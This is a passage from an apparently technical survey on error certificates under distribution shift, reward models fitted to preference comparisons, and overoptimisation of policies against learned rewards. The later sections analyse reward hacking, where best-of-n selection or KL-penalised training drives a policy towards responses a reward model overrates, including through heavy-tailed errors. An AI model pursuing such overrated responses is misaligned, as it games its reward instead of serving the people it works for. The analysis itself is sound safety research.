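as long as the sum of the angles is at most 90 degrees. The worst shift rotates the distribution directly towards the classifier's mistakes.

In the opening example, H is 0.34 and the limit is 36 per cent. The table compares this limit with others for the same shift, ignoring sampling error. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. It equals the discrepancy for a class that contains every labelling. For that class, λ is zero if each input has one correct label, the same before and after the shift.

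| What the team knows about the shift | Value | Limit on deployment error, % |
|---|---|---|
| The group, its new share and the error inside and outside it | 30% share | 31.3 |
| Total variation distance | 0.29 | 31.8 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.34 | 36.4 |
| Second moment of the density ratio | 9.5 | 51.6 |
| Largest density ratio | 30 | 84.0 |

For other shifts, the density-ratio limit can be the lower of the two. If every ratio is at most 1.5, for instance, that limit is 4.2 per cent, although the total variation distance could be as high as 0.33.

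The method of Weber and colleagues needs only the losses on a sample, so it works for a network of any size. They corrected for sampling error and computed certificates that hold with 99 per cent probability for an ImageNet classifier and for language models that classify text. They also tested the certificates on 100,000 randomly altered mixtures of classes for each of two datasets, and the errors stayed within the certified limits.

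In another test, a network learned to classify digits that were green in one class and red in the other. It relied on the colours and failed when the researchers swapped them. For a classifier that makes no mistakes before the shift and is always wrong on swapped images, the formula's limit equals the actual error rate. If 30 per cent of images have swapped colours, both are 30 per cent.

The guarantee applies only if the actual shift falls within the certified radius. When only the label proportions change, anyone who knows the new proportions can calculate the distance. When the inputs change, estimating the distance from data is largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues. A team can certify that the error stays below 50 per cent for every shift up to a distance of 0.43, but the theorem does not show that the actual shift is within that distance.

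### Algorithms that may refuse to certify

*Testable learning with distribution shift* allows the algorithm to examine unlabelled deployment inputs and either return a classifier or reject them. In the basic setting, a function from a known class labels both distributions without errors. The algorithm must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's deployment error is at most ε.
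- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution as before, it accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. But completeness says nothing about harmless shifts, which the algorithm may reject too.

Klivans and his co-authors obtain many of their algorithms by comparing *moments*, the averages of products of up to k features. If any moment of the deployment inputs is too far from its known value for the training distribution, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The proof requires that polynomials just above and just below the true function stay close together on average, and matching moments keep them close in deployment too. The number of moments rises quickly with k, reaching about 4.6 million for 100 features and k = 4.

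For halfspaces through the origin, the algorithm can instead look at the inputs that the remaining plausible rules classify differently. It estimates the rule precisely enough that there are few such inputs in the training data, then accepts only if there are also few in the deployment data. This directly checks for the danger in the opening example, where deployment moved towards inputs that were rare in the sample.

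These guarantees assume a training distribution of a known form, such as a normal distribution or independent coin flips, which photographs and text do not follow. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found that efficient algorithms need some such assumption even to learn halfspaces, if a long-standing problem in learning theory is as hard as researchers believe. They derived this from an equivalence with *PQ learning*, in which the algorithm rejects individual inputs instead of the whole deployment sample. A PQ learner may reject at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, and the probability that it accepts and misclassifies a deployment input must also be at most ε.

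Rejecting individual inputs is often more useful. In the opening example, a PQ learner could reject the group, which would mean rejecting 1 per cent of the old inputs and 30 per cent of deployment inputs. It would make mistakes on about 1.3 per cent of deployment inputs, and someone would still have to deal with the rejected ones.

If no function in the class fits both distributions, the guarantee again depends on the joint error λ. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that it cannot be better than a constant multiple of λ plus ε. An algorithm can meet its definition by accepting and still return a classifier with a high error because the labels have changed. Rejection protects against unfamiliar inputs, but an algorithm that never sees deployment labels cannot detect a change in the labels alone.

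A *tolerant* version must also accept small shifts, up to a tolerance θ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a limit from earlier results on PQ learning:

deployment error ≤ λ₂ + (λ₁ + opt)/(θ + ε) + 2θ + 2ε

λ₁ and λ₂ are the reference classifier's errors before and after the shift, and opt is the lowest training error in the class. With θ = 5 per cent, ε = 1 per cent and λ₁ + opt = 1 per cent, the limit is 28.7 per cent plus λ₂. The paper also gives a direct algorithm that depends less strongly on λ₁ + opt.

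### The extension to neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this type for neural networks. The networks predict numbers instead of labels, and the loss is the root mean squared error. If the algorithm accepts, the loss in deployment is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt and λ are now also measured in this loss.

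The algorithm uses a kernel, a formula that measures the similarity of two inputs as if each had first been expanded into many features. It builds a smaller set of features from the old and new inputs together, then checks on fresh inputs whether these features vary in nearly the same way in both distributions. If they do, any function of these features that has a low squared loss before the shift also has a low squared loss afterwards. Results from polynomial approximation theory show that such functions can approximate the networks in the class.

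For networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the inputs are bounded and certain averages of them are well behaved. For general networks with k units in the first layer and t layers, the running time grows much faster and includes a factor of 2 raised to roughly k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε. With ten units, three layers and ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 1,260, leaving out constants and logarithms.

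The researchers make no assumption about the deployment inputs, but they assume a limit on the size of the deployment labels or on one of their higher moments. They prove that such a limit is necessary, because a rare input with an enormous label can dominate the squared loss without appearing in any sample.

A more basic limitation is that the method certifies only the function it returns, which it fits by polynomial regression with a kernel. The neural networks serve only as a standard of comparison. A team that has trained its own network gets no guarantee for it, although the team could deploy the certified function instead.

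### Shifts that researchers have measured

Even an attempt to reproduce a dataset can shift the data distribution. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. In 2019 they reported that the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

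The original ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, for which Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is about 0.55 points. The measured drop in accuracy on the new images was at least 20 times as large. More images from the original source would have reduced the margin without making the certificate any more accurate for the new images.

A certificate over a Hellinger ball could have allowed for such a drop. For example, a rise in error from 24 to 36 per cent requires a Hellinger distance of at least 0.09 between the two collections. The actual distance may be much larger, and nobody could have determined the right radius from the original test.

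Rosenfeld and Garg tested their bounds on benchmarks that include the new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, satellite images and medical images. Accuracy fell by as much as 70 per cent on some. The bounds remained non-vacuous even for drops of that size, whereas the confidence-based estimates were often much too optimistic.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An average-case bound gives no protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause mistakes. If a classifier errs on 2.8 per cent of inputs, an attacker who tries random ones will need about 36 attempts on average to find a mistake. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly, which makes the error rate in deployment 100 per cent.

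A much lower error rate does not remove the problem. Suppose a classifier fails on one input in a billion, and an attacker finds the failures and submits nothing else. These inputs are then a billion times as common as before, so the density-ratio bound is 100 per cent. Random search would take a billion attempts on average, but an attacker can alter an input step by step and keep the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. A policy optimised against a reward model can cause a similar shift without anyone intending it.

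If an attacker can only make small changes to ordinary inputs, a team can combine formal verification with held-out tests to bound the share of inputs the attacker could exploit. The bound does not cover larger changes or inputs the attacker creates from scratch.

Testable learning and PQ learning go further in one respect, because their guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the distribution of deployment inputs. But the adversary must pick it before the algorithm examines its sample, and the labels must still follow a function that fits the old data. If an attacker changes the inputs after the algorithm has accepted, the guarantee of testable learning no longer holds. A PQ learner would still apply its rule for rejecting inputs, but its error limit would no longer hold.

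## Bounds for reward models fitted to comparisons

A reward model has to produce scores, but the comparisons used to fit it record only which of two responses to a prompt somebody preferred. The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the two. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model assumes that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

1 / ( 1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))) )

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The loss on one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. It equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

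### Comparisons as a classification problem

If the two responses come in random order, a reward model that picks the response with the higher score is a two-label classifier. Its *pairwise error* is the probability that the person preferred the other response. All the earlier bounds for two labels apply, with n as the number of comparisons. They assume only that the comparisons are i.i.d., so they hold even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

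Suppose a team has 100,000 comparisons and a language model fixed before anyone collected them. A compression bound at δ = 0.05 keeps the gap below 0.1 only if the team can describe everything it learned from the comparisons in about 2,900 bits, enough for 180 weights at 16 bits each. A linear head on 4,096 frozen features takes 65,536 bits at the same precision, and the bound then adds 0.48 to the training error. It therefore guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if the training error is below 2 per cent. With a million comparisons, the bound for the same head adds 0.15.

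The linear margin bound can be tighter. If each feature vector has length 1, the difference between two of them has length at most 2. With 100,000 comparisons and a margin of 0.1, the bound then adds 0.13. But it is weaker for responses of similar quality, because their margins tend to be narrow.

These figures assume that every comparison has its own prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that examples sharing a prompt are not i.i.d., so accuracy may depend on the number of prompts as well as the number of examples. If each prompt has four responses and annotators compare all six pairs, 100,000 comparisons come from only 16,667 prompts. A team can treat each prompt as one example and use the reward model's average error over the six pairs as the loss, but the budget for a gap of 0.1 then falls from 2,900 bits to about 480.

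### Recovering the true scores

Other bounds limit the error in the scores themselves. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study linear rewards θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of d features. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with some true weights θ*. Let v be the difference between the two feature vectors in a comparison. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights θ̂ satisfy

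√( average of (v·(θ̂ − θ*))² over the compared pairs ) ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

The left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted score differences. C is an unspecified constant, and γ = 1/(2 + e^S + e^(−S)), where S limits how far apart two scores can be.

The proof compares the slope of the loss with its curvature. At the true weights θ*, the slope is an average of n random terms, each with mean zero, so its size is roughly √(d/n). The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ along every direction in which the compared responses differ. The minimum of the loss therefore cannot be much farther from θ* than √(d/n)/γ. If S is large, γ is tiny, because people almost always choose the better of two responses that differ greatly in quality, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

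Computing a certificate from this formula requires a value for C. Even with C set to 1, the 4,096-feature head and 100,000 comparisons give a bound of 1.9 on the typical error when S, the most that two scores can differ, is 2. When S is 10, the bound is about 4,500. The lemma for pairs sets S to the product of the largest feature length and the largest weight length, but two scores can differ by twice that product. A cautious user would therefore use the doubled value, as the paper's corresponding theorem for longer rankings does.

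The bound controls errors only in directions that the comparisons cover. Suppose one feature records whether a response cites a source, and in every compared pair either both responses do or neither does. The feature then cancels out of every score difference, so its weight could take any permitted value without changing the loss or the left-hand side of the bound. If one pair in 10,000 differed in this feature, the error in its weight could still be 100 times the typical error. Such errors matter if a policy learns to produce responses that differ in ways the annotators rarely saw.

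### When no scores fit the choices

Real choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model for any set of scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, in that case, fitting the model to unlimited data gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. Changing which pairs the annotators see can therefore change the fitted scores, even if nobody's preferences change.

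Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Any strict ranking gets one of the three majorities backwards, so its pairwise error is 44 per cent, while a classifier that judged each pair separately could reach 33 per cent. A bound on pairwise error would still hold for the ranking, but a bound on the distance from the true scores would be meaningless because no true scores exist.

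Pukdee and colleagues also show that the choice probabilities have exactly the Bradley–Terry form if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other. The correct score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. Data in which someone edits a rejected response to produce the preferred one can badly violate this independence. In an artificial test with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases.

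### Margin and connectivity

The same study derives a bound on *accuracy*, here the share of test pairs that the fitted model ranks in the same order as the true scores. A pair keeps its correct order if the error in the predicted score difference is smaller than the true difference. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds k on at most a share (mean squared error)/k² of pairs. Hence, for any k,

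accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true difference of at least k − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The complexity term includes the Rademacher complexity of the score differences, and D is an unspecified constant. *Connectivity* measures how well the compared pairs cover the test pairs. It is the smallest ratio, over any two reward functions in the class, of the mean squared difference between their predictions on the compared pairs to a measure of how much they differ on the test distribution. It plays a role similar to the inverse of the largest density ratio, but depends only on differences that the class can express. For linear rewards, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

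Large margins and high connectivity both help, but neither makes up for a lack of the other. In artificial tests, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not ensure that it was good.

To try this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four preference data sets. They tested all four heads on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions with several responses to each. The table gives averages over five runs.

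| Training data | Margin | Connectivity, × 10⁻⁴ | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, so their comparisons cover general instructions poorly. SHP did better despite its smaller margins. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the highest accuracy, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. This fits the theory, but four data sets are too few to separate the effects of margins and connectivity from those of other differences between the data sets. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

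Pukdee and colleagues do not compute the bound for these heads. If the measured connectivities go into the formula unchanged, they multiply the complexity term by about 660 to 12,000. The bound would then certify nothing here, though connectivity may still help in choosing training data.

### Training pairs chosen from the best of N

Developers often generate N responses to a prompt, take the best as the preferred response and pair it with another as the rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that increasing N raises the margin but reduces connectivity. Their exact results are for the case where the rejected response is a fresh random draw. With unlimited data, the fitted reward model ranks responses correctly, and the margin between two responses grows in proportion to N. For a response that beats 90 per cent of random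 draws and one that beats 45 per cent, the margin grows by about ln 2, or 0.69, with each additional candidate. But as N grows, the comparisons increasingly involve only the very best responses, and connectivity can shrink exponentially.

A larger N should therefore help most when comparisons are scarce. In artificial data, larger values of N did better on small samples, but N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points at 131,072 comparisons. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, and the smaller N never overtook the larger one. The paper's accuracy bound again contains unspecified constants, so it yields no number.

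In the usual version, the rejected response comes from the same N candidates as the preferred one, so the two are dependent and the Bradley–Terry model is generally wrong. As N grows, the fit approaches that of the version with independent responses.

### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

A single reward model has to rank one response above the other even when annotators disagree. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train k reward functions and give each a weight. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The loss is the squared difference between this weight and this share.

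Their generalisation bound uses the *pseudo-dimension*, which extends the VC dimension to functions that return numbers. If the comparisons made by a single reward function have VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average loss on N pairs differs from its expected value by at most

√( 2d′ ln(eN/d′) / N ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k ln(2(d + 1)k)

Halpern and colleagues do not evaluate the bound. For one linear head with 4,096 features, d′ is about 738,000, and the bound is vacuous until there are about 4 million pairs. For an ensemble of eight such heads, it is vacuous until there are about 39 million. The largest of the four data sets in the paper has about 263,000 pairs.

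The expected value in this bound also includes an error that no ensemble can remove. Each pair has only a few annotators, so the recorded share differs from the share in the whole population. With three annotators and a true share of 80 per cent, this adds about 0.05 to the squared loss.

### A PAC-Bayes bound that cannot fall below guessing

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, propose a reward model that first turns its input into random hidden variables. One set, w, represents how much each objective matters for the prompt, and another, z, represents the content of a response. A decoder then computes the score from w and z. They present a PAC-Bayes bound as evidence that this design generalises better than an ordinary reward model:

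true error ≤ training error + √( (D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) )

D is the sum, over all N training pairs, of the divergence between the distribution of the hidden variables for that pair and a fixed prior. Dividing D by 2N − 1 therefore leaves about half the average divergence per pair, which need not shrink as data are added. The added term stays below 0.1 only if the average divergence is below 0.02, so the hidden variables can then carry almost no information about the responses.

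Liu and colleagues compute no value for the bound, but a short argument shows that it is always vacuous:

1. If the hidden variables came from the prior, those of the two responses would be interchangeable, and the decoder would be wrong at least half the time.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, replacing the prior with another distribution changes the probability of any event by at most √(divergence/2).
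3. Averaged over the training pairs, the training error is therefore at least 0.5 − √(D/(2N)).
4. The term that the bound adds is larger than √(D/(2N)), so the total always exceeds 50 per cent.

The derivation also omits any penalty for the trained weights of the networks that produce and decode the hidden variables, although a network could use those weights to memorise its training labels. The random-label check does not reveal this omission, because a limit above 50 per cent is consistent with guessing. The model may still be more accurate than its competitors, but this bound is not evidence of that.

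### What a limit on pairwise error leaves open

Testing on held-out comparisons, each from a separate prompt, avoids these loose bounds, but the bound it gives still covers less than one might expect from the scores.

Comparisons fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the differences between those scores, so pairwise error stays the same. Lee and colleagues note that it also does not change the best policy under the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises divergence from a reference model. But a rule such as "send any response that scores below 2 to a person" compares scores across prompts, so comparisons within prompts cannot certify it, however many there are.

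Pairwise error also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good response have scores of 0, 1 and 2. Raising the last score to 100 leaves every comparison unchanged, but it can change which policy looks best. Under the original scores, a policy that always gives the middling response has the same average score as one that gives the bad and good responses half the time each. With the new scores, the second policy's average is 50 times higher. The results for best-of-N data show that this can happen in practice, since changing N stretches the scores without changing their order. A model can also have a low pairwise error and still misrank the few pairs in which one response is dangerous.

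Numerical ratings contain some of the missing information. Lee and colleagues analyse models fitted to differences between ratings and give explicit constants for a finite list of candidates. At δ = 0.05, their formula limits the typical score error, after subtracting each prompt's average, to about 0.13 for 1,000 candidates with scores between −1 and 1, ratings in the same range with a noise variance of 0.25, and 16,667 prompts with four responses each. The formula assumes that one candidate is exactly right apart from a constant for each prompt. It is vacuous if the candidates are instead all possible 4,096-weight heads at 16 bits per weight.

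### Noise and bias in the labels

A certificate for pairwise error concerns annotators' choices, and people do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9 per cent of comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

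If each person has a settled preference and independently reports the opposite with a fixed probability, agreement of 68 per cent implies that this probability, the noise rate, is 20 per cent. A limit on the observed error can then be converted into a limit on the error against settled preferences. With noise of 20 per cent, an observed limit of 26 per cent becomes (0.26 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40), or 10 per cent. But 75 comparisons are also compatible with noise of 12 per cent, which would give a converted limit of 18 per cent. The conversion doesn't correct for systematic bias. If annotators consistently favour longer answers, a reward model that learns to do the same will have a low pairwise error and a valid certificate.

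People also disagree with one another. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4 per cent of pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent. A model trained on these preferences was 65.7 per cent accurate on held-out pairs. The paper treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit on accuracy and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

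A model can exceed that limit, because always predicting the more popular choice can match a single expert more often than a second expert does. If the experts judge independently, the best possible accuracy against one expert's choices lies between 71.4 and 82.7 per cent. It is at the low end if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the high end if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The model might therefore have had more room for improvement than the paper suggests. Even at the high end, no reward model could have a pairwise error below about 17 per cent on such labels, so more data could never produce a certificate of 10 per cent.

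Majority shares are harder to interpret. In the four data sets that Halpern and colleagues used, one of which had labels from models, the average share of annotators who sided with the majority ranged from 63 to 84 per cent. If annotators chose at random, the average share would be 75 per cent with three annotators and 69 per cent with four. HelpSteer2 had a share of 74 per cent with an average of 3.5 annotators per pair, and MultiPref had 63 per cent with four, so neither share is evidence of real agreement. Ties or the selection of pairs may have lowered these shares. Reddit TL;DR's share of 84 per cent, with between seven and eight annotators per pair, is well above chance.

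Reward models often score higher on benchmarks than the rate at which people agree with each other would suggest. On the four categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 85.4 to 97.1 per cent for their model and 76.7 to 94.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, their model reached 92.4 per cent and the ordinary one 89.0 per cent, but GPT-4 had annotated UltraFeedback.

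Some benchmarks also leave out the pairs on which people disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes one whose makers removed 15 per cent of the samples because annotators could not reach a consensus. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs in which the annotator called one response much better. Suppose a benchmark drops 15 per cent of pairs, and a reward model errs on 8 per cent of the rest but guesses at random on the dropped ones. A held-out test on the filtered pairs would certify an error close to 8 per cent, although the model's error over all pairs is 14.3 per cent.

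## What happens to the guarantee when a policy is optimised against a reward model

A certificate for a reward model covers responses like those in its test sample. Developers then use the scores to change which responses people see, either by picking the best of several or by training the policy. Both methods favour responses with high scores, so they shift the distribution towards responses that the reward model overrates. If optimisation goes far enough, the scores keep rising while the quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

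### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a language model (the *base policy*) independently writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a share p of the base policy's responses. The system can return an overrated response only if at least one of the n is overrated, which has probability at most np by the union bound. The exact probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the system returns an overrated response with this probability if overrated responses outscore all others.

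The limit np also follows from a formula in the best-of-N study by Pukdee and colleagues. If no two responses have the same score, the system returns response y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and G is the probability that it scores lower. F − G is then p, the base probability of y. Since Fⁿ − Gⁿ equals (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹), and the second factor has n terms that are each at most 1, the probability of returning y is at most np.

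If a reward model badly overrates 0.1 per cent of base responses, best-of-100 sampling returns one of them at most 9.5 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 at most 63 per cent. These maximums are reached when the overrated responses score highest. The problem would barely affect the results of a test on random pairs, because only about 0.2 per cent of pairs contain an overrated response.

Suppose a team wants 95 per cent confidence that best-of-100 returns an overrated response at most 1 per cent of the time. It could show that at most 0.01 per cent of base responses are overrated, which requires checking about 30,000 responses and finding none overrated. Or it could run best-of-100 on 300 prompts, check only the selected responses, and again find none overrated. The model writes about 30,000 responses in both tests, but people judge only 300 of them in the second.

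### Regret under a learned reward

*Regret* is the average true reward of a comparison policy, often the best one available, minus that of the policy actually obtained. If a policy maximises the average score, the comparison policy cannot have a higher one. Therefore

regret ≤ underrating of the comparison policy + overrating of the optimised policy

where both terms are averages over the responses of the policy concerned. Lukas Fluri and colleagues gave a 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, the subtitle "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". A case with one prompt and rewards between 0 and 1 shows why.

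Let e be the reward model's average absolute error on sampled responses. If every response has a probability of at least q in the sampled distribution, none can have an error above e/q, so regret is at most 2e/q. A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret. But for any fixed e, regret can be high if some worthless response has a probability of at most e. The reward model could give that response a score of 1 and score all the others correctly, the best of which is worth 0.99. Its average error would be at most e, but the policy that maximises its score would always return the worthless response and have a regret of 0.99.

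For language models, the positive result has no practical use. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so q is at most 10⁻⁹⁴, and no test could establish an error that small.

Guarantees for language models therefore depend on how far a policy moves from the base policy. Let ε be the root mean squared error of the scores on base responses. Let C be the policy's *coverage coefficient*, the average over base responses of its squared density ratio to the base policy (M₂ in the earlier bounds). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error on the policy's own responses by ε√C. For best-of-n without ties, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

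Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the regret of best-of-n, up to a constant, by

R C ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n

where rewards range from 0 to R and C now belongs to the comparison policy. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those of the comparison policy. The second grows because more draws also find more of the reward model's errors. With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and C = 16, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are equal at n of about 140, where each is 0.12. At n = 10,000 the second term is 1, so the bound is vacuous.

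A better proof would not remove this growth, because Huang and colleagues construct problems in which regret rises in proportion to ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that in some problems best-of-n has regret of at least order ε^(2/3) for every n. The lower bound they prove for all methods is only ε√C/4.

### What a KL penalty permits

When developers train a policy on the scores, they usually subtract a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies each response's base probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that if scores span a range R, the density ratio of this policy to the base policy can reach about e^(R/β) when nearly all responses score at the bottom of the range and a rare one scores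 at the top.

Suppose R is 1 and the rare response has a base probability of one in a million. The penalised optimum returns it 2.2 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent of the time at β = 0.05. Always returning it would raise the score by 1 and incur a penalty of β ln(1,000,000), which is 1.38 at β = 0.1 and 0.69 at β = 0.05. The penalty grows slowly as the base probability falls because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio.

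For a fixed β, overrated responses stay rare in the optimised policy if they are rare enough in the base policy. But at R/β = 10, keeping them below 1 per cent requires a base rate below about one in 2.2 million, and certifying that rate would take about 6.6 million responses with no overrated ones.

These figures are for the exact optimum. Actual training stops short of it, so the damage that optimisation does in practice has to be measured.

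### Measured overoptimisation

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human judgements, Gao and colleagues treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores under the large model.

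Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The true score followed these curves, where a and b depend on the reward model:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats (units of natural logarithm).

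Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty only made training settle earlier and did not raise the true score at any given divergence, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

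Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which treats GPT-4's judgements as the truth, reports overoptimisation in these methods too. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits its results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of the number of comparisons, M, more precisely. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which the true score peaked. The height of the peak was close to a linear function of √(ln M). For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2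 per cent of the variation in peak height, compared with 99.0 per cent for ln M and 80.3 per cent for √M. √(ln M) fitted clearly better than ln M only for the larger reward models. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raised √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

They derive this slow growth from a model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A policy based on M comparisons, with divergence K from the base policy, can then improve the average true reward by at most

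σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of responses relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so the gain cannot exceed what the best of the relevant ones offers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence allowed should grow in step with ln(pM).

This theorem cannot serve as a certificate, because it limits the benefit of optimisation rather than the harm. The measured peaks also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers located them using the true scores, which a team with only a learned reward model does not have. The researchers tested neither human preferences nor actual policy training.

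### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues considered a simple explanation in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed fraction of the gain in score, equal to the true reward's share of the score's variance. The true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Since the measured curves do fall, either the noise has another distribution or something else causes the fall.

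A KL penalty can fail completely if the errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that the base policy's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, independently of the true reward. A new policy could copy the base policy 99.9 per cent of the time and otherwise return a response with an error above one million. The base policy returns such a response with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹⁸), or about 0.04 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-two selection. The average score rises by at least 1,000, but the average true reward does not change.

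Raising the threshold can increase the score without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The penalised score therefore has no maximum for any β, and a high value is not evidence that the policy has improved. This cannot happen when the errors are normally distributed, because a divergence of K then raises the average error by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

A team can clip the scores to a range of width R, which restores the limit of e^(R/β) on the density ratio. But with R = 1,000 and β = 1, this limit is e^1000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The team also can't learn much about the tail from held-out comparisons, because the responses that cause the damage are too rare to appear in them.

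### Chi-squared penalties and coverage

A *chi-squared penalty* grows with the square of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. It equals β(C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient. The best policy under this penalty has the density ratio

max( 0, (score − λ)/β )

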